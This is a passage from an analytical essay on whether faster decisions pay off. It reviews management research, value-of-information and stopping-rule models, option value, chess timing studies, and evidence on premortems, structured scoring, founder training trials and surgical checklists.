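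The study covered only 117 decisions, so a pattern that depends on three things at once could be partly luck. The evidence that speed helps in rich, fast-changing markets is statistically strong, but the evidence that it hurts in hostile ones is weaker. The p-value for that harm is 0.028, meaning that a result at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if speed had no effect there. The survey also left out firms with fewer than 50 employees, and therefore most startups and most AI safety organisations.

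### How much is a correlation of 0.2?

Kolev and colleagues distinguish three kinds of speed and report the average correlation of each with performance. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, and its square gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with variation in speed. For decision speed, the correlation is 0.21, so that share is about 4% (0.21 × 0.21).

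In other words, if you picked two firms at random, the faster one would perform better about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if speed and performance were unrelated. The last two columns of the table give this comparison for each kind of speed, assuming that the effects are ordinary correlations and that speed and performance both follow bell curves.

| Kind of speed | Average effect | Share of variation in performance | How often the faster of two firms does better |
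|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 0.21 | 4.4% | 57% |
| Carrying out decisions | 0.22 | 4.8% | 57% |
| Responding to rivals | 0.10 | 1.0% | 53% |

A 57% chance is a useful edge for a firm that makes many decisions, and few management habits would probably do much better on their own. But it is much too small to support the belief that the faster company usually wins. Responding to rivals shows the weakest link of the three, although it most resembles Boyd's contest between two opponents.

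An average can also hide large differences between firms. If the correlation were 0.4 in half of the firms and zero in the other half, the average would still be about 0.2 but describe neither group. Kolev and colleagues found that the effects vary with the context and with the methods of the study. *Organizational speed as a dynamic capability* (Dykes, Hughes-Morgan and colleagues, 2019), an earlier review by four of the same five researchers, describes some of the conditions. For example, fast expansion abroad works out better for firms with spare resources. Adding alliances quickly tends to reduce profits, but less so for firms that form them regularly and have learned how. After a merger, speed can help or hurt depending on how similar the two firms are.

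Most of those examples concern how fast firms carry out their plans, so they offer little evidence about how long managers should think beforehand. Dykes and colleagues themselves complain that studies of decision speed tend to leave out what the firm did next, and that research on quick responses often omits how the firm chose them. A company that decided in a week but took two years to act could still count as fast in a study of decision speed.

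### Does the speed cause the success?

These studies compared firms that already decided quickly with firms that already decided slowly, rather than speeding up decisions at some firms and leaving others alone. The two groups could differ in many other ways.

The most serious problem with comparing fast and slow decisions may be that easy decisions are quicker. Managers can approve an obviously good purchase in a week and argue for months about a doubtful one. Suppose that easy decisions succeed 90% of the time after a week of thought and 92% after a month, while hard ones succeed 40% of the time after a week and 60% after a month. Sensible managers would spend a week on the easy ones and a month on the hard ones. Quick decisions would then succeed 90% of the time and slow ones 60%, which might lead someone to conclude that managers should hurry, even though extra time improves both kinds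 of decision. Hurrying the hard ones would lower their success rate from 60% to 40%.

Researchers who study chess can account for differences in difficulty, because a computer can grade every move and rate how hard the position was, but nobody can do the same for a decision to enter a new market. Baum and Wally may have avoided part of this problem because, according to Shepherd and colleagues, they used hypothetical choices. If every chief executive considered the same choices, none of them could look fast merely because their firm had easier ones. However, people may make hypothetical choices faster than they would make the same choices with real money at stake.

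Success may also make firms faster. A profitable company can hire consultants, pay for a quick feasibility study and survive a mistake, so its managers have less reason to hesitate. Baum and Wally reduced this problem by measuring performance after speed, but firms that were doing well in 1996 were probably more likely than others to be doing well in 2000, however fast they made decisions. Shepherd and colleagues accounted for each firm's profits over the previous five years and found no sign of hidden causes in a statistical test. Such tests rest on assumptions, and the researchers say they would need to follow firms over time to make a stronger claim about causes.

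A third possibility is that good teams decide both faster and better. *Fast and High-Quality Decision-Making*, a follow-up article by Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, argues this using 117 strategic decisions and six interviews with top managers. They think that executives who talk constantly and share what they know reach agreement sooner and make better choices. Eisenhardt's fast teams look rather like this too, with their frequent meetings and trusted advisers. If the article is right, a badly run team that halved its meetings would decide faster but not better.

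Managers' reports of how fast they decided can also be coloured by how the decision turned out. Shepherd and colleagues measured speed with three questions, one of which was whether the team had taken "too long" compared with rivals. If a decision has failed, a manager may well say that it took too long, however long it actually took. Executives at Presidential told Eisenhardt that their decision was good and that the only problem was how long it took. They may have been right, but that is also a fairly comfortable explanation for managers whose firm is losing money. Eisenhardt at least checked their accounts against dates.

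Surveys of companies miss the ones that have already failed. In a footnote to his letter for 2015, Bezos says there is "undoubtedly some survivorship bias", because companies that habitually make Type 1 decisions with a light process go extinct before they get large. If reckless firms fail early, the fast firms left to study are the ones whose gambles worked. But slow firms fail too. Eisenhardt opens her article with Gavilan Computer, which raised $31 million, lost its technical lead through delay and indecision, and filed for bankruptcy in 1984. Surveys of surviving firms can't show which way the bias runs, because that depends on whether haste or delay causes more firms to fail.

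Most of these problems make speed look better than it is. Crude measurement has the opposite effect, because errors in measuring speed usually weaken its correlation with anything else. On balance, a firm that merely hurried would probably gain less than you would expect from the 0.21, and a firm in a hostile market might do worse. Randomised trials that train founders to test their ideas are better evidence of cause and effect, but the training changes how founders decide, not just how soon.

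### New firms that hurry

Startup doctrine is mostly advice for new firms, which the larger surveys cover badly. The limited evidence on them looks less encouraging. In 2005 the management scholar Daniel Forbes found that new firms that made fast strategic decisions were less likely to survive, according to Shepherd and colleagues. Leslie Perlow and colleagues studied a single company that fell into what they called a speed trap, in which each round of rapid decisions led to more rapid decisions, until the company went bankrupt. One company can't show how common this is, and the firms in Forbes's study may have hurried because they were already in trouble. But his finding counts against the idea that survival depends on moving first and fixing things later.

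The argument for capturing a market early is also weaker because rivals can learn from the first company to enter. That company pays to find out what customers want, while the second can see which features failed, choose newer technology and avoid the most expensive mistakes. Shepherd and colleagues think that a first mover can hold its lead more easily in a rich market, because its rivals have opportunities of their own to pursue. In a hostile market, rivals have few other opportunities, so they copy it. A startup could therefore rely on the blitzscaling argument most safely where growth is plentiful and customers find it hard to leave.

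Growing early also gives up some of the advantages that Zuckerberg and Bezos were counting on. A company with ten employees and a thousand users can build another product if the first one turns out to be wrong. A company with a thousand employees has to retrain or dismiss people, break contracts and explain the change to investors. It may learn faster because it has more users, but it is less able to act on what it learns. When to grow is therefore a separate question from how fast to make decisions in general. A startup could run weekly experiments for a year, deciding quickly each time, and still take its time over the decision to expand.

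The market for advanced AI changes quickly and attracts a great deal of money. These are roughly the conditions that favour fast decisions, so the evidence gives AI developers some commercial reason to decide fast. However, all of these studies measure a decision's success by its effect on the firm. A product that made money but harmed people outside the company could count as a success in all of them, so they are a poor guide to whether an AI developer should take longer over a safety decision.

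If the five researchers spend a fortnight comparing four agendas, they are already quick by Eisenhardt's standards, since her fastest firm took six weeks over a major decision. Her findings support comparing the four side by side, asking someone experienced, and agreeing beforehand who will choose if the team can't. The researchers would find it harder to copy Zap's daily figures, because Zap's executives could see by the evening how many computers they had sold, while a research agenda may produce nothing so clear for months.

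## When is more thinking worth the delay?

Another day of thought is worth the delay when the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the loss from waiting. Few people on either side of the dispute would reject this rule, but they disagree about how large the gain and the loss usually are. Even invented numbers help show which facts about a decision make the most difference.

### What information is worth

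The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Suppose the five researchers have narrowed their choice to two agendas. Agenda A would produce 10 units of useful results. Agenda B would produce either 16 or 2, with equal chances, so it averages 9. If they have to choose today, they should choose A and expect 10. If they could find out first how good B is, they would choose B when it is worth 16 and A when B is worth 2. That averages 13, so the information is worth 3 units.

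The value of information is E[max u] − max E[u], where u is what an option yields, max selects the best option, and E averages over everything the team might learn. The first term is the average result if the team learns more before choosing and can pick the best option in each case. The second is the average result if it chooses without learning more and has to pick the single option with the best average.

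If B could only be worth 8 or 2, the team would choose A whatever it found out, so the information would be worth nothing. Such research can still feel productive because the team learns a lot about B. It helps to ask beforehand which findings would change the choice.

The value of information also limits how much delay the team should accept. Suppose the results are due in 26 weeks and shrink in proportion to the time lost. If finding out about B takes two weeks, the expected result falls from 13 units to 12, which is still more than the 10 from starting on A immediately. If it takes six weeks, the two plans are equal, and if it takes longer, the team should start on A without investigating B.

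### How long to think when the window may close

Information usually arrives bit by bit, so the team also needs a stopping rule, which says when to stop gathering evidence and choose. Suppose a team would choose rightly 60% of the time if it chose today, and could never do better than 90% however long it thought. Let q(t) be its chance of choosing rightly after t days:

q(t) = 0.9 − 0.3e^(−t/5)

The chance rises to 79% after five days, 86% after ten and 89% after twenty, so most of the improvement comes early.

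Meanwhile the window, the period during which the choice can still have its effect, may close without warning. If it closes at a rate of h per day, it lasts 1/h days on average, and the chance that it is still open after t days is e^(−ht). A right choice pays 1 if the window is open. A wrong choice pays nothing, and neither does a missed window. The expected payoff is then:

q(t)e^(−ht)

The best time to stop is when the percentage growth rate of q equals h, the rate at which the window is closing. That is when q′(t)/q(t) = h, where q′(t) is the rate at which q is rising. Solving this gives t = 5 ln((1 + 5h)/(15h)). If the answer is zero or negative, the team should choose at once.

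| Average window | Best time to think | Chance of choosing rightly | Expected payoff | Payoff from choosing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 days | 17.6 days | 89% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 50 days | 6.5 days | 82% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 10 days | None | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the 10-day window, the team should choose at once, even though it will be wrong 40% of the time. Thinking initially raises its chance of being right by 0.06 a day, which is 10% of the starting 0.60, but the window also closes at a rate of 10% a day. The gain therefore matches the loss only at the very start, and then falls below it as thinking becomes less productive. The 500-day window is ten times as long as the 50-day one but justifies less than three times as much thinking, because the team eventually has little left to learn.

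These results depend heavily on the window closing at random. If the team knew the window would stay open for exactly ten days, it could think until just before the deadline and be right 86% of the time. An estimate of "about ten days" can therefore justify ten days of thought or none, depending on whether the window closes on a fixed date or could close tomorrow.

The five researchers have a 26-week deadline and need part of that time to do the work. If the value of a right choice is proportional to the time left after making it, the same learning curve gives about 12 days of thought, close to the fortnight they were considering. The exact length matters little, since anything from one to three weeks loses less than 3% of the maximum value. Whether thinking helps matters much more. If Anna Salamon is right to distrust the available maps of what would help, and thinking could raise the team's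 chances of choosing correctly only from 60% to 65%, the best plan would be about five days of thought, which would beat choosing at once by only about 2%.

### When a wrong choice does harm

So far a wrong choice has been no worse than a missed window. Suppose instead that it does as much harm as a right choice does good, giving it a payoff of −1. The expected payoff becomes (2q(t) − 1)e^(−ht), and the 10-day window now justifies about four days of thought. Choosing at once has an expected payoff of only 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4), so even a small improvement in q increases it by a large proportion. Four days of thought raises it to 0.36, even with a one-in-three chance that the window closes first.

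The team can accept the risk of missing the window because a missed window counts as zero, which is better than doing harm. If missing the window were as bad as choosing wrongly, the best plan would again be to choose at once. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to think or act. Someone who expects a catastrophe unless the team acts will want to act sooner than someone who worries mainly that the team will make things worse.

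### When the team can undo a mistake

Now suppose the team notices a wrong choice after two days and can undo it without penalty, and the window again averages 50 days. If the team chooses at once, it is right 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it switches to the right option two days later, when there is a 96% chance (e^(−0.04)) that the window is still open. The expected payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.96, or about 0.98, compared with 0.72 for thinking first and then making an irreversible choice.

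A fairer comparison lets the careful team undo its mistakes too. Its payoff then rises to 0.87, which is still lower than the payoff from choosing at once. A team learns whether an option works by trying it for two days, but after six and a half days of thinking it still has an 18% chance of being wrong.

This result needs several assumptions:

- The second choice is always right, as it would be if there were only two options. This turns out not to matter much. With four options, and the other three equally likely to be right when the favourite fails, trying them in turn still yields 0.97.
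- Undoing a mistake costs nothing. With two options, some thinking beforehand pays once each mistake costs more than about a quarter of what success is worth.
- The team notices its mistake quickly. If that took more than about 17 days, some thinking beforehand would pay even if undoing the mistake were free.

Bezos's two-way doors often meet these conditions, but research agendas, with their slow feedback, often don't.

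### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

Economists have mostly studied decisions that nobody can undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers the net benefits of going ahead in some important cases, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Once a developer has built over a valley, for example, nobody can act on later discoveries about what the valley was worth. They called the value of being able to act on such discoveries quasi-option value, though many economists now call it option value.

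The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could be preserved or cleared for farming. Preserving it for now yields a total benefit of 320 if the forest proves valuable and stays, 60 if it proves less valuable and stays, and 140 if farmers clear it later. We can complete the example by assuming that the forest is equally likely to prove valuable or less valuable, and that clearing it today would yield 200. Preserving it forever would yield 190 on average, so someone who had to decide today would clear it. Someone who could wait would keep the forest if it proved valuable and clear it otherwise, for an average of 230.

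The option value in this example is 40, because waiting and learning is worth 230 and preserving the forest without learning anything is worth 190. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) expresses option value as an expected maximum minus a maximum of expectations, like the value of information above. The option value can't be negative, because people can ignore what they learn if it's useless. If nobody will learn anything by waiting, the option value is zero, no matter how irreversible the decision is.

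Acting now can be better than waiting even when the option value is positive. If clearing the forest today yielded 250 instead of 200, the option value would still be 40, but clearing would be the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, say that an earlier critic had confused the option value with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative. They quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an action may be worth taking even though it is irreversible.

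Option value can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) modelled a firm choosing when to make an irreversible investment whose costs and benefits keep changing. In their simulations, under reasonable assumptions, the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the costs, even if investing sooner would be profitable.

Field evidence on the size of option value is thin and mixed. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. It also describes a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents wanted compensation for committing now instead of taking another year to learn more, and the amount came to over 75% of what they would pay in total.

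Arrow and Fisher assume that information arrives while the decision-maker waits, but sometimes the decision-maker has to act to get it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much is there. This strengthens the case for at least some drilling. They think environmental costs are usually different, because biologists can study the plants in a forest without anyone clearing it. A research agenda probably involves both kinds of learning. The five researchers can ask an AI company now whether it would use their results, but they may have to start work to discover the technical obstacles.

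When a decision isn't all-or-nothing, such as how much money to commit, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the usual preference for flexibility holds much more widely than earlier economists thought. Those economists had found cases in which the prospect of learning more could justify a larger commitment now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher discuss two real exceptions, but argue that both are probably unimportant in practice.

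Waiting can have irreversible effects too. The OECD points out that a government that delays controls on global warming avoids spending money it can't recover, but allows warming it can't reverse. Preferring to keep options open doesn't settle that decision, because either course closes some of them. AI safety teams face a similar problem if their results would be useless after a particular model is trained.

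### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The worked example fixed the amount of thinking in advance. It would be better to decide when to stop based on what the team learns along the way, because a team that finds a fatal flaw in one agenda on the first morning doesn't need to spend the rest of the fortnight comparing agendas.

Psychologists often describe this kind of stopping with the drift-diffusion model. In the model, a running score starts at zero. Evidence for one option raises it and evidence for the other lowers it. The evidence is noisy, so the score wanders, but on average it drifts towards the better option. The person chooses the first option if the score reaches an upper threshold and the second if it reaches a lower one.

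When the first option is better, the score at time t is X(t) = μt + σW(t), where μ is the strength of the evidence, σ is the amount of noise, and W(t) is Brownian motion, a standard model of continuous random movement. When the second option is better, μt becomes −μt. The person stops when X(t) reaches b or −b. If the two options were equally likely to be better at the start, the person chooses correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2μb/σ²)).

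Moving the thresholds further from zero makes decisions slower but more accurate. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), which applies these models to behaviour in traffic, calls this the speed-accuracy trade-off and treats the distance between thresholds as a measure of caution. Under the formula, decision time rises much faster than accuracy. If the thresholds make someone right 75% of the time, doubling their distance from zero raises accuracy to 90%, but decisions take 3.2 times as long on average. Tripling the original distance raises accuracy to 96%, and decisions take 5.6 times as long as they did at first.

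The best thresholds maximise the expected payoff minus cτ, where c is the cost per unit of time and τ is the stopping time. According to *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (2019), these thresholds should stay constant over time if the noise and the cost are constant and the person knows how strong the evidence will be, but not which option it will favour. In that case, someone whose score is back at zero after an hour knows no more than at the start and faces the same problem.

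People choosing between research agendas or houses don't usually know how different the options are. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, show that the longer such a person deliberates, the smaller the estimated difference they should need before choosing. If two options still look equally good after a long and informative comparison, they probably are about equally good, so choosing the worse one would do little harm. New evidence also changes a well-informed person's mind less. A team that has compared two agendas carefully for a month without finding a clear winner should probably pick one. But if its evidence was poor, the tie may mean that the team hasn't learned much.

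Deadlines can also justify lowering the threshold as time runs out. In an experiment in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), the best threshold stayed level for most of each trial and then fell sharply. Most participants lowered their thresholds, but not in this pattern.

Harder problems don't always justify more thinking time. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) shows that people who stop optimally decide quickly on very easy problems, because the answer soon becomes clear, and on very hard ones, because finding the answer would take too long. They spend longest on problems in between. The worked example follows the same pattern. The 5 in q(t) sets how slowly the team learns, and with the 50-day window it justifies 6.5 days of thought. Changing the 5 to 1, for a much easier problem, reduces this to 2.8 days, and changing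 it to 20, for a much harder one, reduces it to 3.1 days. At 25 or more, the team should choose at once. A big strategic question that the team has little hope of settling may therefore justify only a short discussion.

### Fast and slow moves in chess

Chess offers a rare chance to compare experts' quick and slow decisions. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) examines 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional games played between 2014 and 2017. All the players had ratings of at least 2,500, the level required for the grandmaster title. The study left out each player's first fifteen moves, which are often memorised, and checked the rest with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Players chose the move Stockfish rated best 56.5% of the time and took 2.7 minutes per move on average.

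Each extra minute that a player spent on a move was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of finding the best one. The drop was 1.6 points after the researchers accounted for the time left on the player's clock and the difficulty of the position. They measured difficulty by how many positions the program had to search and how much better the best move was than the second best.

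Among equally difficult moves that took equally long, having ten more minutes on the clock was also associated with a 0.6-percentage-point higher chance of finding the best move. Without adjusting for difficulty and time spent, ten more minutes was associated with a 1.9-point lower chance.

Both findings make sense if players, like managers, take longer over harder decisions. Having more time on the clock also leads players to think for longer. Ten extra minutes on the clock went with nearly a minute more on the next move. This helps explain why having more time left seems to harm play until the researchers compare moves that took equally long.

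Suppose two players each spend three minutes on a move, one with an hour left and the other with five minutes. The first could easily have kept thinking, so she probably stopped because she had found a move she trusted. The second may have stopped because he was running out of time. In the drift-diffusion model, the player with an hour left sets a higher threshold, so she has stronger evidence when she stops. Sunde and colleagues suggest that she may also be under less stress.

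Fudenberg and colleagues predict that a person's quick choices will be right more often than their slow ones if the person has accurate expectations about how hard the problems will be. They show that making someone decide later would give that person more information and so tend to improve the choice. But people who choose when to stop tend to stop early when the evidence is clear or the problem is easy. When expectations are accurate, those two effects always outweigh the benefit of extra information. The pattern can reverse between people, because someone who finds thinking burdensome may decide faster than a more patient colleague and be wrong more often.

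The chess results therefore don't show that players would improve by hurrying. Some positions are hard for people in ways the program doesn't measure, which could explain why slow moves still look worse after the adjustments. Having plenty of time left may also help less than it appears to, since a player with an hour left may stop thinking after three minutes because her position is easier. Sunde and colleagues also found that the link between longer thought and fewer best moves was stronger in complex positions, and suggested that extra thought may not help there. But that pattern reversed when they measured how much worse each move was than the best one, so it is weak evidence against thinking hard about complicated problems. A better test would give randomly chosen players extra time and see whether their moves improved.

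## Do deliberative practices repay the time they take?

Most practices recommended for careful decisions take between a few minutes and a few days, so they don't have to improve a decision much to be worth the time. Some of them probably are worth it, but researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others. The best evidence comes from trials that taught startup founders to test their ideas. Practices from the psychology of judgment take less time and are better known, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

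### Private estimates before discussion

Private estimates are the simplest part of decision hygiene, and would take the five researchers about an hour.

Part of the case for them is arithmetic. Suppose each researcher estimates how long an agenda will take, and the random errors in their estimates have a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. If the errors are unrelated, the average of n estimates has a typical error of σ/√n, so averaging five estimates removes 55% of it. If the errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the typical error of the average is:

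σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between the estimates' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging five estimates removes only 23% of the error, and averaging a hundred would remove only 29%. Discussion before people make their estimates tends to raise ρ, as in Sibony's example of the boss who speaks first. Five colleagues who have read the same papers may already have a fairly high ρ, so they might gain more from asking one outsider than several more colleagues.

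Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that everybody makes. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which have reported results. The average forecast predicted the real effects quite well, but forecasters on average overestimated their size.

Software teams use a version of this practice called planning poker, in which each developer picks a card with an estimate on it and everyone turns the cards over together. One study concluded that it makes teams less optimistic. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of such studies, questions this conclusion because nothing in the procedure pushes the estimates towards realism. Seeing how widely the estimates vary could still make people less sure of their own.

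Working alone first may also help people think of more options. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a meta-analysis which found that people produce fewer distinct ideas when they brainstorm as a group than when they brainstorm alone.

All of this evidence is indirect. It suggests that private estimates make a group's numbers more accurate and its list of ideas longer, but none of it compares important decisions that groups made with and without private estimates.

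### Scoring the options in parts

Kahneman, Sibony and the management scholar Dan Lovallo proposed a longer procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Its users first list the handful of qualities that matter for the decision. They assess each option on each quality separately, ideally with different people doing different assessments. At the decision meeting they go through the qualities one at a time, and everyone gives a private score before the discussion. No one says which option looks best overall until the group has gone through every quality.

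The five researchers might score each agenda on how tractable it is, how much it would help if it worked, whether an AI company would use the results, and how well it suits their skills. They could still choose the agenda with the second-highest total if they had a good reason. The NZ Herald reports that Kahneman told an interviewer an essential purpose of the protocol is "to delay intuition", which still leaves room for intuition later. The delay is meant to reduce the risk that someone who likes an agenda early on will then judge it tractable, important and well suited to the team because they already like it.

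Four agendas and four qualities require 16 assessments. If one person does each assessment in half an hour, the total is eight hours of work, or less than two hours per researcher. Including a meeting of a few hours, the team could finish in a day.

*The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from *Noise*, describes its method as mainly a way to reduce noise and recommends it for companies, hospitals, universities and government agencies. However, the evidence behind it comes from hiring, where interviewers who ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers separately tend to predict job performance better than those who form one overall impression. There seems to be no published trial comparing strategic decisions made with and without the protocol.

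Some of the benefit probably carries over, since a company choosing between acquisitions is also rating several complicated things on incomplete information. But an employer who hires hundreds of people can check later which scores predicted good work and drop the ones that didn't. A team that picks one agenda a year can't do this, so it may keep scoring a quality that makes no difference. Under uncertainty, even a method that is better on average will sometimes pick the worse option, so no procedure can deliver what Sydney Business Insights' *making better decisions every time* promises from a rigorous, systematic approach.

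### The premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Team members spend a few minutes alone writing down reasons, then take turns reading them out until the group has heard them all. The project manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan. The Alliance for Decision Education advises setting aside one to two hours for the exercise.

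In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed, which makes it easier to criticise the plan without seeming disloyal. Klein describes a project to give military planners new algorithms. One man, who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, said during the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

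Klein's article also makes the often-repeated claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for it by 30%. Jason Collins checks this claim in *The premortem*. In the 1989 experiment behind the claim, people listed about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

Several later experiments measured confidence. In one that Collins describes, 178 students evaluated a lockdown plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. Keysor and colleagues found a similar drop among 53 students considering a response to a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group. Most people are probably too confident in their plans, so a drop in confidence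 is often an improvement, but a team can lose confidence in a plan without making it better.

Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, and a related paper report the best test of whether premortems produce better ideas. The study randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Half the teams learned to do a premortem and half learned to brainstorm. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Experts who didn't know which method a team had used scored its work.

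The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project the exercise was based on. In this experiment, the premortem produced these better results in the same amount of time as the other method. But the sample was small, with 101 people in about 20 teams, and nobody carried out the improved plans.

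*Premortem light* (2016) reports an experiment in which people did carry out their plans. Small teams drawn from 48 US officer cadets completed six field challenges. They used a quick premortem for half the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the premortem, they made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. This is the most direct evidence that a premortem repays its time, but the challenges were short physical tasks in which a bad plan fails within minutes, and there can't have been many teams.

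The largest study is less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (2021), by Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, summarises three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants made predictions about basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, while others imagined success, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did none of these. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but people who did it blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were also no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

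The participants worked alone, so none of them was speaking up in a group that had politely kept quiet, as the man in Klein's story did. If premortems help mostly by getting people to speak up, Gandhi and colleagues may have left out the most useful part. Their result still suggests the sensible precaution of asking for causes that the team could do something about.

Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes Kahneman as guessing that a premortem on a plan people are about to adopt usually leads them to make useful changes without abandoning it. If he was right, the five researchers shouldn't rely on a premortem to reveal that they have picked the wrong agenda. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes a broader use, in which people imagine that one of their judgments has proved wrong. A team could do this for its ranking of the agendas, before it has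 a plan to defend.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

The founder trials examined a practice that does lead people to abandon ideas. In the first trial, Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, 2020) randomly divided 116 Italian startups into two groups and gave both ten training sessions. They taught founders in one group to behave like scientists by stating a theory of why their business would work, deriving predictions from it, testing them, and changing their minds if the predictions failed. The other group used whatever method they liked.

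*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three more trials, bringing the total to 759 firms. Both groups again learned the same business tools and ways of collecting evidence, such as interviews and surveys. The same instructors taught both groups, at different times. The trials therefore tested the effect of the scientific method separately from the benefit of good training in general.

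One London founder in the scientific group sold consumer electronics. His theory was that customers don't understand technology and only want their particular problem solved, so he should advertise solutions and hide the technical details. He tried this by advertising some memory cards as the answer for specific devices. They sold much better than the cards he advertised the usual way, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

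Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks for up to 16 months, or nine months in London. The table shows the difference the scientific training made in each trial. A pivot here means a major change to what the firm offers or whom it sells to.

| Trial | Firms | Chance of abandoning the project | Number of pivots | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (p = 0.65) | +0.26 (p = 0.02) | +€10,799 (p = 0.13) |
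| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (p = 0.04) | +0.01 (p = 0.86) | +€1,517 (p = 0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (p = 0.08) | −0.47 (p = 0.19) | +€3,254 (p = 0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (p = 0.04) | −0.04 (p = 0.59) | +€12,228 (p = 0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (p = 0.001) | −0.05 (p = 0.49) | +€6,999 (p = 0.03) |

The evidence is most convincing for the effect on abandoning projects. The effect is in the same direction in all four trials, and the pooled result is very unlikely to be due to chance. About a third of all the firms abandoned their projects, which implies that roughly 39% of founders with scientific training did so, compared with 29% of the others.

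Camuffo and colleagues also report that the trained founders abandoned projects about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. That average includes the two-thirds of the 759 firms that never quit, so part of the difference probably comes from more founders quitting, not from the same founders quitting sooner. Either way, a practice that sounds slow led some founders to decide to quit sooner.

Camuffo and colleagues count quitting as a success because it frees a founder to do something better. But nobody can observe what the abandoned ideas would have earned, and some may have been good. The researchers think the training makes founders more doubtful, so they demand a higher chance of success before committing to an idea. But founders who became too doubtful would also quit more often. The trained group earned more on average even though more of its members had quit, which is somewhat reassuring.

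The revenue difference is sensitive to one firm's results, though. Average revenue was €15,754, but many firms earned nothing and one earned nearly €1.5 million. With about 380 firms in each group, that firm alone raised its group's average by about €3,900. It could account for more than half of the €6,999 difference if it was in the trained group, but if it was in the other group, the training did more for the remaining firms than the difference suggests.

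The results for pivots, or changes of direction, have been the least stable. The 2020 study found that the training led to more pivots. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making: Large Scale Replication and Extension*, an early draft of the pooled study, reported fewer. The published version found no clear effect on the total, but trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice. A plausible explanation is that founders with a theory change direction once, for a reason, and then stop. Camuffo and colleagues developed this explanation after seeing the data, and they say that other researchers still need to test it directly.

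### When a practice becomes compulsory

The founders had volunteered for the training, and instructors gave them feedback on their own businesses. Many organisations simply require careful procedures, and the results can be very different, as in surgery.

Surgical teams go through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name, and count the sponges afterwards. This takes a few minutes. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

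Very few practices in any field save that much for a few minutes' work. But the hospitals had agreed to take part, their staff knew researchers were watching, and there was no comparison group of similar hospitals without the checklist.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. The province had started requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. The risk of death was 0.71% before adoption and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86% to 3.82%.

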